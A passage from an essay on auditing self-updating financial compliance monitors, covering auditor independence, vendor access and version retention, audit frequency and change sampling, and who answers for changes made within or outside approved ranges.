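An auditor needs the independence and standing that US regulators expect of people who provide effective challenge. ESMA says that, in monitoring live trading, the head of a trading desk isn't independent of the desk's traders, and an IT department usually doesn't have the powers or tools to challenge a trader. By the same reasoning, the person who built a monitor shouldn't audit it, and neither should anyone whose budget depends on having few alerts.

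An auditor's independence does little good if the firm chooses what the auditor sees, so the auditor should pick the cases and run the replay rather than accept a printout of the results. One simple test is to choose a random moment, such as 14:32 on 9 June, and ask the firm to reproduce a decision the monitor made then. If the firm gets a different answer or has lost the old rules, the auditor knows, without reading any code, that the firm cannot reliably reproduce the monitor's decisions.

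Auditing is harder when the monitor belongs to a vendor. The FCA found that some firms had a poor understanding of how the outside algorithms they used had been developed, and that firms using such algorithms relied on the vendor's own simulation tests. A vendor may have good reasons to keep its code secret, since competitors could copy it and criminals could learn how to evade the monitor.

Even so, ESMA says that a firm using another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for following the rules. The firm's contract should give it access to data, test documents and records, and let the firm suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent. For a self-updating monitor, the contract should also require the vendor to keep old versions running or be able to restore them. The auditor could then send the same test cases to the March version and the current one without seeing the code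 of either. If the vendor overwrites its model every night, the auditor can't make this comparison, even if the contract grants access.

### How often to audit

A yearly audit could cover every change to a monitor that updates itself daily, because a year of daily changes is only 365 records. At half an hour each, an auditor could read all of them in about 183 hours, or roughly five weeks of work. A large bank could afford this for an important monitor.

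For most monitors, the auditor will read only a sample of the changes. If 5% of the 365 changes are faulty, a random sample of 60 will include at least one faulty change more than 95% of the time. But if there is a single disastrous change, the sample will include it only 16% of the time (60 / 365). The auditor should therefore read the changes with the largest effects first, then add a random sample of the rest. Ranking the changes by effect requires replay results for every change, which a program can produce each night.

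Some systems, like Cloudflare's, change too often even for this. The auditor then has to focus on the procedure that makes the changes and the limits on it, and check individual changes only when something unusual happens.

A fixed audit schedule also makes little sense when one monitor changes daily and another hasn't changed for three years. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's note, reports that the US guidance of April 2026 dropped the expectation of an annual review, and suggests that banks may want to keep one for their most important models. A firm could audit at least once a year, and sooner if the monitor's decisions have changed by more than, say, 5% since the last audit. The yearly minimum is still necessary because an unchanged monitor can become outdated.

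### Who answers for a change that nobody reviewed?

The firm is responsible to the regulator for any change the monitor makes to its own rules. ESMA says that a firm can't transfer this responsibility to a vendor, and it would be strange if the firm could transfer it to software. But a firm can pay a fine without anyone there having a reason to be more careful, so it also matters which person is responsible for the change.

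New York's annual certification makes the board or senior officers partly responsible for this. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Regulation Addressing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Requirements* (2016), they certify that they have reviewed the necessary documents and opinions, which can come from outside vendors, and have taken all necessary steps to confirm compliance. An officer would find it hard to certify this honestly if a monitor had rewritten its rules all year and nobody had checked the changes.

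The fairest person to hold responsible for a change inside an approved range is the person who approved the range. The compliance officer decided in January that 74 would be acceptable, even though the monitor made the change on 3 March. Blaming the officer for a change they never saw would be unfair if they had no choice about the range, but an officer unwilling to answer for 74 can approve a range that stops at 72.

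The objection is much stronger when the officer has too much to review. Quadri describes a firm with 200 agents, each producing 5 to 10 suggested changes a week, or 1,000 to 2,000 in total. At three minutes each, one person would need 50 to 100 hours a week to review them. Quadri expects strong pressure to approve the small changes automatically and argues that firms should resist it, for example by letting people review similar changes in batches. KYA itself makes an exception for some outside recommendations, which the software may apply on its own if the customer has listed them in advance and they only tighten the rules. If a manager gives one officer 2,000 changes a week and something goes wrong, the manager should answer for it as well.

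If a monitor makes a change outside any approved range, whoever was responsible for keeping it within its limits should answer for the failure, even if the change turns out well. The firm should restore the last approved version and rerun the affected cases on it. Otherwise staff may learn that unapproved changes are acceptable as long as the results look fine.

The firm has to name the people responsible before anything goes wrong, since few will volunteer afterwards. If the compliance officer leaves in June, for example, the successor should either accept in writing the range within which the monitor can set its own threshold, 66 to 74, or let it lapse. If it lapses, the monitor keeps its last approved threshold and needs approval before changing it again.
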